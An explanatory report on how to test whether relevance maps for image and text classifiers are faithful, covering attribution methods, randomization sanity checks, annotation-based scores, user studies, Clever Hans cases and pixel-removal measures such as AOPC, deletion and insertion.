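# How to test whether a relevance map is correct when no correct answer is known

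## What a relevance map claims and why there is no answer key

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. It takes a list of numbers, called features, and computes a score for each category. Its prediction is the category with the highest score. In a photograph, the features are the pixels. VGG-16, an image network common in this research, takes photographs of 224 by 224 pixels (50,176 in all) and computes a score for each of 1,000 categories, including "greater Swiss mountain dog". In a text, the features are words or pieces of words. A classifier might give the film review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" a score of 0.9 for "positive".

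A relevance map gives each input feature a number meant to show how much that feature mattered to one prediction. For a photograph of a dog in snow, the map might be bright on the dog's head and dark on the snow. For a written review, "superb" might get a large positive score and "thin" a small negative one. An attribution method is a procedure that produces such maps from a model and an input.

People want these maps because a model can give the right answer for the wrong reason. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) describes medical images with artefacts that are unrelated to the disease but happen to correlate with the diagnosis in the training data. A map that gave high scores to such an artefact would reveal that the model relied on it before the model was used in a clinic, provided the map was correct. This report is about how to check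 whether a map is correct.

### How the main methods produce their scores

It is easy to see what each feature contributed to a linear model's output, because the model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A deep network stacks many layers of such sums with nonlinear steps between them, so the effect of one pixel depends on the values of the others.

The gradient of a score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, ranked pixels by the size of this rate, which takes a single backward pass through the network to compute. Gradient times input multiplies the rate by the pixel's own value, by analogy with weight times value in a linear model.

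Both can go wrong where the function is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example: f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). Moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the function stops rising at x = 1, so the gradient at 2 is zero and x gets no credit for a change that it alone produced. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a reference input x′ (the baseline, often a black image), moves in a straight line to the real input x, and accumulates the gradient on the way:

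IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the average gradient along the line is ½ and the distance is 2, so x gets a score of 1. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the output at x and the output at the baseline.

Gradient maps of deep networks tend to be speckled. *SmoothGrad* (2017) adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their gradient maps. A variant squares each gradient before averaging, so positive and negative values don't cancel and large ones count more.

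Guided Backpropagation alters the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal at units that were switched off for this input. The guided version also blocks negative signals, so its result is no longer the gradient of the score. Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer, where the network holds a stack of coarse grids, each recording where some pattern occurs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains that the method weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score over that grid, adds the weighted grids together and sets negative values to zero. Software then enlarges the result to the size of the image. Layer-wise relevance propagation redistributes the output score backwards, layer by layer, in proportion to each neuron's contribution, using rules designed to keep the total constant.

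Occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), needs no gradients. It covers one part of the image at a time and records how far the class score falls. Shapley values, which come from game theory, extend the idea to combinations of features. A feature's Shapley value is the change in output when that feature is added to those before it, averaged over all possible orders. The number of combinations doubles with each additional feature, so practical versions such as KernelSHAP sample them. LIME, a closely related method, fits a small linear model to the network's outputs on many partly masked copies of the input and uses the coefficients as scores.

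### Why nobody has the true scores

Researchers grade a classifier by comparing its predictions with human labels, but nobody can supply the corresponding labels for a relevance map. As Samek and colleagues point out, an expert would have to understand how the network decides before writing down the correct explanation, and anyone with that understanding would not need the map. A radiologist can mark the tumour on a scan, but the mark records what the radiologist considers relevant, and the network may have used a ruler lying next to the tumour instead.

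This makes it hard to tell where an error comes from. Suppose the map for the mountain dog marks the snow as relevant. The attribution method may be poor, or it may be good and the network has learned to associate this breed with snow. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate faults in the model, faults in the attribution method, and artefacts from altering the input. They argued instead from axioms, which are properties that any acceptable method should have.

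Axioms do not settle which scores are correct either, even for a model simple enough to understand completely. For example, the output of min(x₁, x₂) rises from 0 to 1 between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because the smaller value alone fixes the output. Shapley values give each feature ½, because neither can raise the output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues, who designed one of the two methods, concede that it seems "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result. A single method can also give different scores depending on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey apply Integrated Gradients to the product x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). The scores are (½, ½) from the baseline (0, 0), but (0, 1) from the baseline (1, 0), because x₁ does not change between that baseline and the input.

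The question "how much did this feature matter?" is incomplete until we specify which input we are comparing against and which other features are present. Much of the work on testing maps consists of choosing a version of this question that an experiment can answer, most often by removing features and recording how the output changes.

### Different maps for the same prediction

The lack of an answer key is a problem in practice because different methods can disagree about the same prediction. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, applied four methods to one network's prediction that a patient had diabetes. SHAP, a family of Shapley-based methods, scored the patient's body mass index as evidence against diabetes, while Integrated Gradients scored it as evidence for diabetes.

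Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often explanation methods disagree. They compared six methods on tables, text and images, partly by rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods order the features identically, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. On a table describing criminal defendants by only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative correlations on multiple individual predictions. On news articles, they compared each method's top 11 words, and for most pairs of methods, under a tenth of the words appeared at the same rank in both lists. On photographs, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 across pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP reached about 0.90, but they ranked whole image regions, and there are far fewer regions than pixels to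 rank.

LIME and KernelSHAP both fit a linear model to masked copies of the input and differ mainly in how they weight the copies, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is correct. Some of the disagreement between other methods probably arises because they measure different things. On the tabular data, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients multiply the gradients by the feature's value or its difference from a baseline, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad do not.

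Practitioners have no good way to choose between conflicting explanations. Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 had often run into them. In a separate survey, 86% of responses on how to resolve a conflict were either an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or an admission of not knowing.

### Faithful maps and plausible maps

Keeping the map that looks most sensible is an arbitrary rule, because a map can look sensible without showing what the model used. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its output. If the network did rely on snow, the map with the bright snow is faithful even though it looks implausible, and a tidy outline of the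 dog would be plausible but false. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that has little to do with the model. That may be worse than giving the judge no explanation.

They also argue that better human performance does not establish faithfulness, using an invented system as an example. The system highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, although the highlighted tokens had nothing to do with the output. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should use neither human judgements of quality nor human-made labels. A map must also be able to explain the model's mistakes, and labels of what the model should have used can't show whether it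 does.

Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method is faithful everywhere, and they propose measuring degrees of faithfulness, which may vary between models, tasks and regions of the input space. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, distinguish local attribution, which concerns the features of one input, from global attribution, which concerns the importance of features across a dataset. Tests of local maps usually report an average over many inputs. A good average is a reason to prefer a method, but it cannot show that the map for a particular patient is good.

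### What the model uses and what the data contain

A feature can carry information about the correct label without the model using it. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using survey records of 25,535 people. They left body mass index out of the model. One version of Shapley values, which breaks the statistical links between features when it removes some of them, gave body mass index a score of zero. Another version, which preserves those links, gave it a nonzero score because it is correlated with features the model does use.

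Chen and colleagues think that each version suits a different purpose. A rejected loan applicant needs to know what the bank's model uses, while a biologist looking for genes that affect the response to a drug cares little about any particular model. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response, the version that spreads credit over correlated features recovered more of the 40. The other version did better in their loan experiment, which set each applicant's top-ranked features to the average value and measured the fall in predicted risk. This result was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model this version's score for a feature is exactly the change in output when the feature moves to its average.

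*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) makes such distinctions exact by defining what it means for a feature not to matter. A feature is irrelevant in the functional sense if changing it alone never changes the model's output. It is irrelevant in the conditional statistical sense if it adds no information about the label once all the other features are known. It is irrelevant in the predictive sense if the best model without it does as well as the best model with it. It is irrelevant in the causal sense if intervening on it leaves the real outcome unchanged.

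Functional relevance can differ from statistical and predictive relevance even when there are only two features. Suppose two identical sensors always report the same temperature, and the model reads only sensor A. Functionally, only A matters. Statistically and predictively, neither sensor matters, because each is redundant given the other. A second model that applies the same function to sensor B would make the same prediction on every real input, but a faithful map of it would mark B as relevant instead of A.

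*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that retraining the same kind of model from a different random starting point can change which feature ranks highest, and that 68% of 77 public datasets showed this instability. It also proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of all of them can both reflect the individual model and stay the same after retraining. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) used SHAP to compare models that make the same predictions and found that their explanations still differed, mainly because of the type of model. An unstable map may therefore still be faithful to the model it explains.

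The example of the two sensors also shows why a tester has to alter inputs. The two models behave identically on real data because the sensors never differ there, so a tester can distinguish the models only with an input on which the sensors do differ. Removing a feature from the inputs to a fixed model creates such inputs and so gives evidence about what that model uses. Training a new model after the removal comes closer to testing what the data contain.

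### Three meanings of "held out"

Developers fit a model to training data and measure its accuracy on held-out data, which are examples they kept out of training. Without this separation, a model that had only memorised its training examples would appear highly accurate. In tests of relevance maps, "held out" can mean three different things, and papers do not always specify which.

A relevance map can be made for an input that was not in the model's training data. Simonyan and colleagues trained their network on 1.2 million images and displayed maps for images from a separate test set. The network's score for a training image may depend on memorised details, in which case even a faithful map of that score would be a poor guide to how the network treats new photographs.

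It can also refer to examples that were not used to choose the attribution method. Integrated Gradients needs a baseline and SmoothGrad needs a noise level. Someone who tries twenty combinations of method and settings on 500 images and reports the best score on the same images overstates its quality, even if the network was not trained on them. Testing the chosen combination on new images from the same source corrects for this, but does not show that it suits other kinds of data. Gevaert and colleagues evaluated methods on eight image datasets and found that results on one did not necessarily carry over to another.

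When the tester trains a new model on altered data, "held out" refers to that model's test set. The tester removes features from the training and test images by the same rule, trains the new model only on the altered training images, and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. If the tester had also used those test images to decide which attribution method to try, they would be held out from the new model but not from the choice of method.

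## Judging maps by eye and by human annotations

The easiest way to check a relevance map is to look at it, but a viewer can judge only whether the map is plausible. If a method outlined the main object in every photograph, its maps would look right even for a network that recognised dogs by the snow around them. To find out whether a map depends on the model, a tester has to change the model and see whether the map changes.

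### Maps that barely change when the model does

An edge detector is a filter that marks where an image's brightness changes sharply. It needs no classifier or training data. Given a photograph of a bird, it draws the bird's outline, which could easily be mistaken for an explanation of why a network recognised the bird. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared the maps of common attribution methods with the output of an edge detector and found some of them strikingly similar to it. The paper proposed two tests to identify methods that behave like edge detectors. Later retraining experiments used an edge filter as a control.

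The first test removes what the network has learned by replacing its weights with random numbers. They computed a map for a trained network, randomized the top layer (the one nearest the output), and computed the map again. Then they randomized the next layer down as well, and continued until no trained weights remained. In a variant, they randomized one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in the others. The largest network was Inception v3, which classifies photographs from the ImageNet collection, and the smaller ones classified images of handwritten digits or clothing. To compare the maps, they used rank correlation and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns in two images and equals 1 when the images are identical.

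Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when layers were randomized. Guided Backpropagation maps stayed almost the same however much of the network was random, and so did those of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation by Grad-CAM. For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the shape of the bird was still visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. With signs included, however, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

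In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels to destroy their relationship to the images, then trained networks until they had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on held-out images. Their Gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps differed substantially from those of networks trained on the true labels. Guided Backpropagation maps changed somewhat, but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, many scores changed sign, but the digit remained easy to see. An analyst could have mistaken these maps for explanations of a working classifier.

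Two mechanisms help explain why the image stays visible in the map. First, some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values, so the image itself appears in the map. This is clearest for a handwritten digit on a black background, because black pixels have the value zero and get a score of zero whatever the gradient is. Second, convolutional layers apply the same small filters at every position. In a network with a single such layer, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. The same units are active throughout a uniform area, so the gradient is constant there, but the pattern of activity changes at an edge. Even a random filter therefore produces a map with visible edges.

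### Why Guided Backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain mathematically why Guided Backpropagation is so insensitive. Take a network with one layer of filters, followed by weights that connect the filters to a class score, and set all the numbers at random. A filter w is active on an image patch y when w·y is positive. Let Vᵢ be the weight from filter i to the class score. Up to a scaling factor, the patch contributes the following to each map, with both sums running over the active filters:

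Gradient: Σ Vᵢ wᵢ

Guided Backpropagation: Σ max(Vᵢ, 0) wᵢ

In the gradient, positive and negative values of Vᵢ cancel and leave noise. Guided Backpropagation discards the negative values, so it adds up the active filters using only positive multipliers. These filters point in random directions, except that each lies on the same side as y. With enough filters, their components perpendicular to y average out, and the sum points in the direction of the patch. Doing this for every patch reassembles the image, whichever class score the calculation started from.

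The prediction held when Nie and colleagues gave a photograph of a tabby cat to a random network with 256 filters. Guided Backpropagation produced a recognisable cat, and the plain gradient produced noise. In a trained VGG-16, Guided Backpropagation recovers only part of the image. The trained filters do not respond to patches without edges or other learned patterns, so much of the background drops out. This makes the map look more like an explanation, but the map barely changes when the tester asks about a different class.

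They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the Guided Backpropagation map hardly changed, even though the classification had. A viewer choosing between the two methods by appearance would probably have preferred Guided Backpropagation.

### Problems with the randomization tests

A map can also stay the same for reasons other than a flaw in the attribution method. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a correct map of the trained network should highlight it, and a map of a random network might reasonably do so too. They therefore built tasks with more than one object, where they knew the location of the relevant one. In one task, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing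 to images of digits, then trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit. In another, they paired photographs, such as an espresso with a baboon, and only one photograph in each pair determined the label.

In their examples, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that mattered to each trained network, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. The method therefore depends at least partly on training, which is compatible with the theory of partial recovery because training determines which patches the filters let through. However, the evidence is mainly example maps, and the problem remains that one network's maps for different classes look nearly the same.

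Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the way the tests measure change. The similarity index contains this factor, in which A and B are the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C₂ is a small constant:

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

If the maps are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. An attribution method that returned fresh random noise each time would therefore get an almost perfect result. Gradient maps of deep networks resemble noise, which may explain part of their success.

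They also argue that a faithful map should not change completely, because a partly randomized network keeps some of its old behaviour. If a pixel has no effect on the output of the layers that are still trained, it cannot affect any layer above them, so its score should be near zero both before and after randomization. In one photograph, the surface of a lake was irrelevant both times. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a signal around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of ResNet-34, which has skip connections, its scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original ones.

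Strongly active units also tend to stay influential when the weights above them are random. If one of two equal-sized groups of units has activations ten times as large as the other's and contributes positively to the next unit, the weaker group has only about a 3% chance of matching or exceeding that contribution, according to the paper's formula.

These arguments help explain why two kinds of test conflict. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the same researchers replaced the highest-scoring regions with blurred copies and recorded how far the class score fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did substantially better than gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, although they had done worse in randomization tests. Some of the researchers helped invent layer-wise relevance propagation and so have a stake in the dispute, but the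 argument about noise does not depend on which method one prefers.

Binder and colleagues accept that changing a model's behaviour should change its explanations. They recommend using randomization only to check whether it affects a map at all, not to rank the methods that pass. That seems right, and it limits what a pass can show. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) draws a stronger conclusion. It reports low similarity after randomization and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model uses, although random noise would also have given low similarity.

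### Scoring maps against boxes and outlines

Human annotations let testers score a map numerically instead of judging it by eye. Someone draws a box around the object in a photograph, or a radiologist outlines a tumour on a scan, and the tester measures how well the map agrees with the drawing. The pointing game measures how often the map's highest-scoring pixel falls inside the marked region. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the map's total relevance that falls inside that region. Both are easy to compute and repeatable once the annotations exist, but when a model relies on the background, a map that correctly shows this gets a lower score.

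The same kind of measurement can be taken as evidence about the model instead of the map. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) divided the average relevance outside the object's bounding box by the average inside it, for two classifiers. The ratio was generally higher for the Fisher vector model, an older type of classifier, than for a deep network, and they concluded that the older model relied more on the background. A researcher scoring attribution methods would have taken the same high ratio as evidence of a bad map. We can't tell from the ratio alone whether the map is wrong or the model relies on the background.

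In a brain-scan experiment, overlap improved without clear evidence that the maps had become more faithful. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained networks to distinguish three types of tumour, using 3,064 images from 233 patients. They trained one version normally and the other with an additional objective that rewarded Grad-CAM maps for changing in the same way as the image when it was flipped or cropped. Neither version saw the tumour outlines during training. They split the data by patient into five parts and tested on each part in turn.

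| Measure | Ordinary training | With map consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Pointing game | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Relevance mass inside the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Restoring pixels, most relevant first (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Removing pixels, most relevant first (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removing whole regions, most relevant first (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

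Agreement with the tumour outlines rose on both measures. Of the three scores based on changing the image, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. The improvement and the decline were no larger than the variation between the five parts of the data, so they are weak evidence in either direction. The experiment used one dataset, one attribution method and one random seed. It supports the narrow conclusion that a map's better overlap with a lesion does not establish that the model relies more on the lesion.

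Both networks classified over 94% of pituitary tumours correctly, yet the highest-scoring pixel fell inside the tumour less than 13% of the time. Grad-CAM may have missed the tumour, or the networks may have used something else. The second explanation is realistic because Akter and colleagues cite earlier work showing that information outside the tumour, such as which brain slice is pictured, can reveal the tumour type in this dataset.

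### Do maps help people predict a model?

User studies can test whether a map helps people do a task, rather than ask them whether it looks right. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 people online and tested whether maps helped them predict a classifier's answers, including its mistakes. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its answers for seven new images. One group saw no maps, six groups saw maps from different attribution methods, and a control group saw maps that marked visually striking areas and did not depend on the classifier.

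Participants saw maps only while learning, so they could not use them as hints during the test. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights punctuation whenever the classifier is wrong. Its maps would help people who could see them during the test, but people would not learn from them how the classifier treats new inputs.

The benefit depended on the task. The first classifier distinguished huskies from wolves and had learned to use the background. In the final round, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted 84.1% of its answers, compared with 62.9% for those who had seen no maps and 61.4% for the control group. The second classifier distinguished two families of leaves that non-experts struggle to tell apart. Gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped on this task, and Grad-CAM no longer had a statistically significant advantage. No method helped on the third task,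 which used ImageNet photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, half of them misclassified.

Colin and colleagues suggest that the fox maps failed because they show where the evidence is but not what it is. If the classifier uses the ears to identify both species, a person cannot tell from a bright patch on the ears which ear shape belongs to a red fox. In support, they found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike.

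They also compared each method's usefulness with its removal score and found a weak, possibly negative, relationship. A faithful map can evidently be useless to someone who cannot interpret it. However, the comparison covers only six methods on three tasks, and the removal score is an imperfect measure of faithfulness. This kind of user study also tests the map, the display and the person together, so when people fail, it is hard to tell which was responsible.

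### Do maps reveal a fault nobody suspects?

In the husky experiment, the background was easy to recognise as a possible cue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied whether explanations help when the user does not know what to look for. They planted irrelevant cues in training images. For example, they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of all children before puberty, so that a network estimating bone age could learn to rely on the tag. They then tested whether each network relied on the cue by adding it to new images. They counted a network as faulty if this changed its answer to the class associated with the cue more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10% of the time.

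Maps of the faulty networks highlighted a visible tag, but maps of normal networks often highlighted it too. On photographs of dogs, the researchers compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag. Plain gradient maps had an average similarity to the ideal map of 0.71 for the faulty network and 0.76 for the normal one. A highlighted tag was therefore poor evidence that the network used it. None of the attribution methods reliably revealed a network's dependence on a blurred background.

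The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned a random half of the participants that the classifier might rely on irrelevant cues. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, some saw the training images that had most influenced a prediction, and others saw results from TCAV, which measures how much a concept named by the user affects the prediction of a class. The table gives the median ratings.

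| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

SmoothGrad made people somewhat more cautious about the faulty model, but their median rating was still 3, the middle of the scale, instead of 4. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV results rejected the model. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, however, that some explanations may detect unknown cues effectively. The user study is still a good reason not to treat an unremarkable set of maps as proof that a model is sound.

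### Clever Hans and the missing horse

Inspection has nevertheless led researchers to real faults. Researchers use the name "Clever Hans" for models that get the right answer from an unintended cue. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand questions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that he had learned to read the questioner's facial expressions and could not answer when he couldn't see their face.

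Lapuschkin and colleagues found such a case in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. Their Fisher vector classifier recognised horses almost as well as a deep network did, with average precision of 80.45% against 81.60%. Layer-wise relevance propagation maps highlighted the horse and rider for the deep network, but often highlighted the lower left corner of the photograph for the Fisher vector classifier. About a fifth of the horse images had a copyright tag in that corner. Held-out accuracy had not revealed the problem because the test images had the same tags.

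The strange map was only a clue that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag, so the researchers tested this by editing images. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the classifier no longer recognised a horse, while the deep network's prediction barely changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse. These edits are strong evidence that the tag affected the classifier's decisions, but they do not validate the map's scores for the rest of the image.

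The researchers made a similar inference about hurdles, with less evidence. Both classifiers recognised horses more often in images with hurdles. The deep network's maps highlighted the jumping horse and its rider, so the researchers concluded that this network did not use the hurdle itself. Removing the hurdles from the photographs would test this conclusion more directly.

Looking at maps one by one also failed to reveal a fault in the deep network. The researchers had inspected its maps for all 20 categories and noticed nothing wrong with those for aeroplanes. They then used a clustering program to group similar maps, and one group had high relevance along the top and bottom borders. The network required square images, so the software had filled the extra space by copying pixels from the edge of each photograph. For aeroplanes, this usually produced a strip of plain blue sky.

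To test whether the network used these strips, the researchers filled the space in other ways. Random noise lowered the aeroplane score the most, and a uniform sky-blue strip lowered it much less. They also tried the fillings on photographs from the other 19 categories, where sky-blue strips tended to raise the aeroplane score. The effect was larger for strips above and below the picture than for those at the sides, as one would expect if the network had learned to associate aeroplanes with empty sky.

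## Removing highlighted features from a trained model

Deleting the copyright tag from a horse photograph tested whether a classifier relied on that tag. A removal test applies the same idea to a whole relevance map. A program removes features in order, from most to least relevant according to the map, and records the model's output after each step. If the map correctly identifies the features the model relied on, the predicted class's score should fall quickly. The test requires no retraining or annotation.

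### Flipping pixels and scrambling regions

In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015), Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation and checked it with a procedure now called pixel flipping. Their network recognised handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy. Nearly every pixel in the images is either black or white, so they coded black as 1 and white as −1. They flipped a pixel by multiplying its value by −1, which turned black to white or white to black.

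Flipping the pixels with the highest relevance scores first made the network's score for the correct digit fall fast, and the network eventually chose a different digit. The digit's score fell much more slowly when the flipping started with pixels whose relevance scores were closest to zero. The map had therefore separated pixels that mattered to this network from pixels that mattered little.

Some of the highest-scoring pixels were blank. A 3 differs from an 8 partly because its left side is open, and flipping high-scoring blank pixels turned 3s into 8s. If Bach and colleagues had scored the map against an outline of the digit, they would have counted those pixels as errors.

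Flipping suits black-and-white digits, but a pixel in a colour photograph has no obvious opposite. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, generalised the procedure to region perturbation, which works as follows:

1. Rank small regions of the image by the map, most relevant first.
2. Record the model's score for the class it predicts.
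3. Replace every pixel in the top-ranked region with a random value and record the score for the same class again.
4. Continue down the ranking until L regions have new values, without restoring the earlier ones.
5. Average the falls in score over all steps, and then over all images.

The result is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). If x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements, the area for one image is:

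AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σₖ₌₀ᴸ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)]

A larger area means that the score fell sooner, which counts in the map's favour.

### An example to check by hand

Suppose a model computes f = 3a + 2b + c + 0d. All four inputs equal 1, so the output is 6. The tester removes a feature by setting it to 0. The correct ranking is a, b, c, d.

| Order of removal | Output at each step | Area |
|---|---|---|
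| a, b, c, d (correct) | 6, 3, 1, 0, 0 | 4.0 |
| d, c, b, a (reversed) | 6, 6, 5, 3, 0 | 2.0 |
| Random, averaged over all orders | 6, 4.5, 3, 1.5, 0 | 3.0 |

With the correct order, the output falls below its starting value by 0, 3, 5, 6 and 6. These add up to 20, and dividing by the five steps gives an area of 4.0. Every order starts at 6 and ends at 0, so the orders differ only in how soon the output falls. A random ranking is an essential control because it produces an area of 3.0 by chance alone, which might otherwise seem like a good result because it is half of the original output.

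The area depends only on the order of the features. A map with the scores 100, 2, 1 and 0 would also get 4.0, although it greatly exaggerates the importance of a.

### The comparison on three photograph collections

Samek and colleagues compared maps made by layer-wise relevance propagation, the size of the gradient, and deconvolution, an older method that sends a signal backwards through the network and discards negative values. They used 5,040 images from each of three collections. SUN397 and MIT Places contain scenes, while ILSVRC2012, a version of ImageNet, contains mostly objects. In each image, they replaced the first 100 regions in the ranking with random values. Each region measured 9 by 9 pixels, so together they covered 15.7% of the image. They repeated this ten times with new random values, which required about five million runs of the network for each kind of map on each collection.

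Samek and colleagues found the largest areas for layer-wise relevance propagation on all three collections. Deconvolution came second and clearly beat a random ranking. Gradient maps did worst. On SUN397 they did worse than the random ranking, although the same network's gradient maps beat it on MIT Places, at least over the early steps. Samek and colleagues suggest that the gradients were less dependable on SUN397 because the network had learned from MIT Places images, which are somewhat different. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

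The advantage over a random ranking was much larger on ILSVRC2012 than on the scene collections. A cluttered scene contains evidence almost everywhere, so even deleting regions in random order soon removes some of it. In another experiment, on the small photographs in CIFAR-10, the area rose with the network's accuracy during training. The area therefore depends on the images and the model as well as the map, so a tester can compare attribution methods fairly only on the same model and images.

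Several of the researchers had helped to invent layer-wise relevance propagation, which performed best, but they kept the settings from the earlier paper instead of tuning them for this test. They also point out that its maps compress into smaller files, averaging 154 kilobytes on SUN397 against 166 for deconvolution and 183 for gradients. File size is weaker evidence, because a small file shows only that a map is tidy, and a blank map would compress best. It is also unclear how much of each fall in score came from lost information and how much from the distribution shift that patches of random colour create.

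### Removing pixels and putting them back

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two tests that became common for photographs. In the deletion test, a program sets pixels to zero, most relevant first, and plots the probability of the predicted class against the fraction of pixels removed. The score is the area under this curve, and a smaller area is better because it means the probability fell quickly. In the insertion test, the program starts with a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, most relevant first. A larger area is better in this test because it means the first few pixels were enough to bring the prediction back.

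RISE itself is an attribution method. It shows the network thousands of copies of an image with random parts darkened, and a pixel's score is the average class probability over the copies in which that pixel is visible. Petsiuk and colleagues reported these results on ImageNet for a network called ResNet-50:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with a sliding square | 0.142 | 0.662 |
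| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |

RISE scored best on both tests. However, it measures importance by darkening parts of the image and recording the class probability, much as the deletion test does, so part of its lead on deletion may come from this similarity. The comparison also doesn't include a random ranking, so we can't tell how much better than chance each method did.

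Insertion is closely related to removing features in the opposite order, as DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, notes in its catalogue of evaluation measures. In the four-feature example, restoring a, b, c and d to an empty input gives the outputs 0, 3, 5, 6 and 6. Removing the least relevant feature first gives the same outputs in reverse. The two tests are equivalent only if they use the same replacement value. Petsiuk and colleagues used black for deletion and a blur for insertion, so their two scores come from different sets of altered images.

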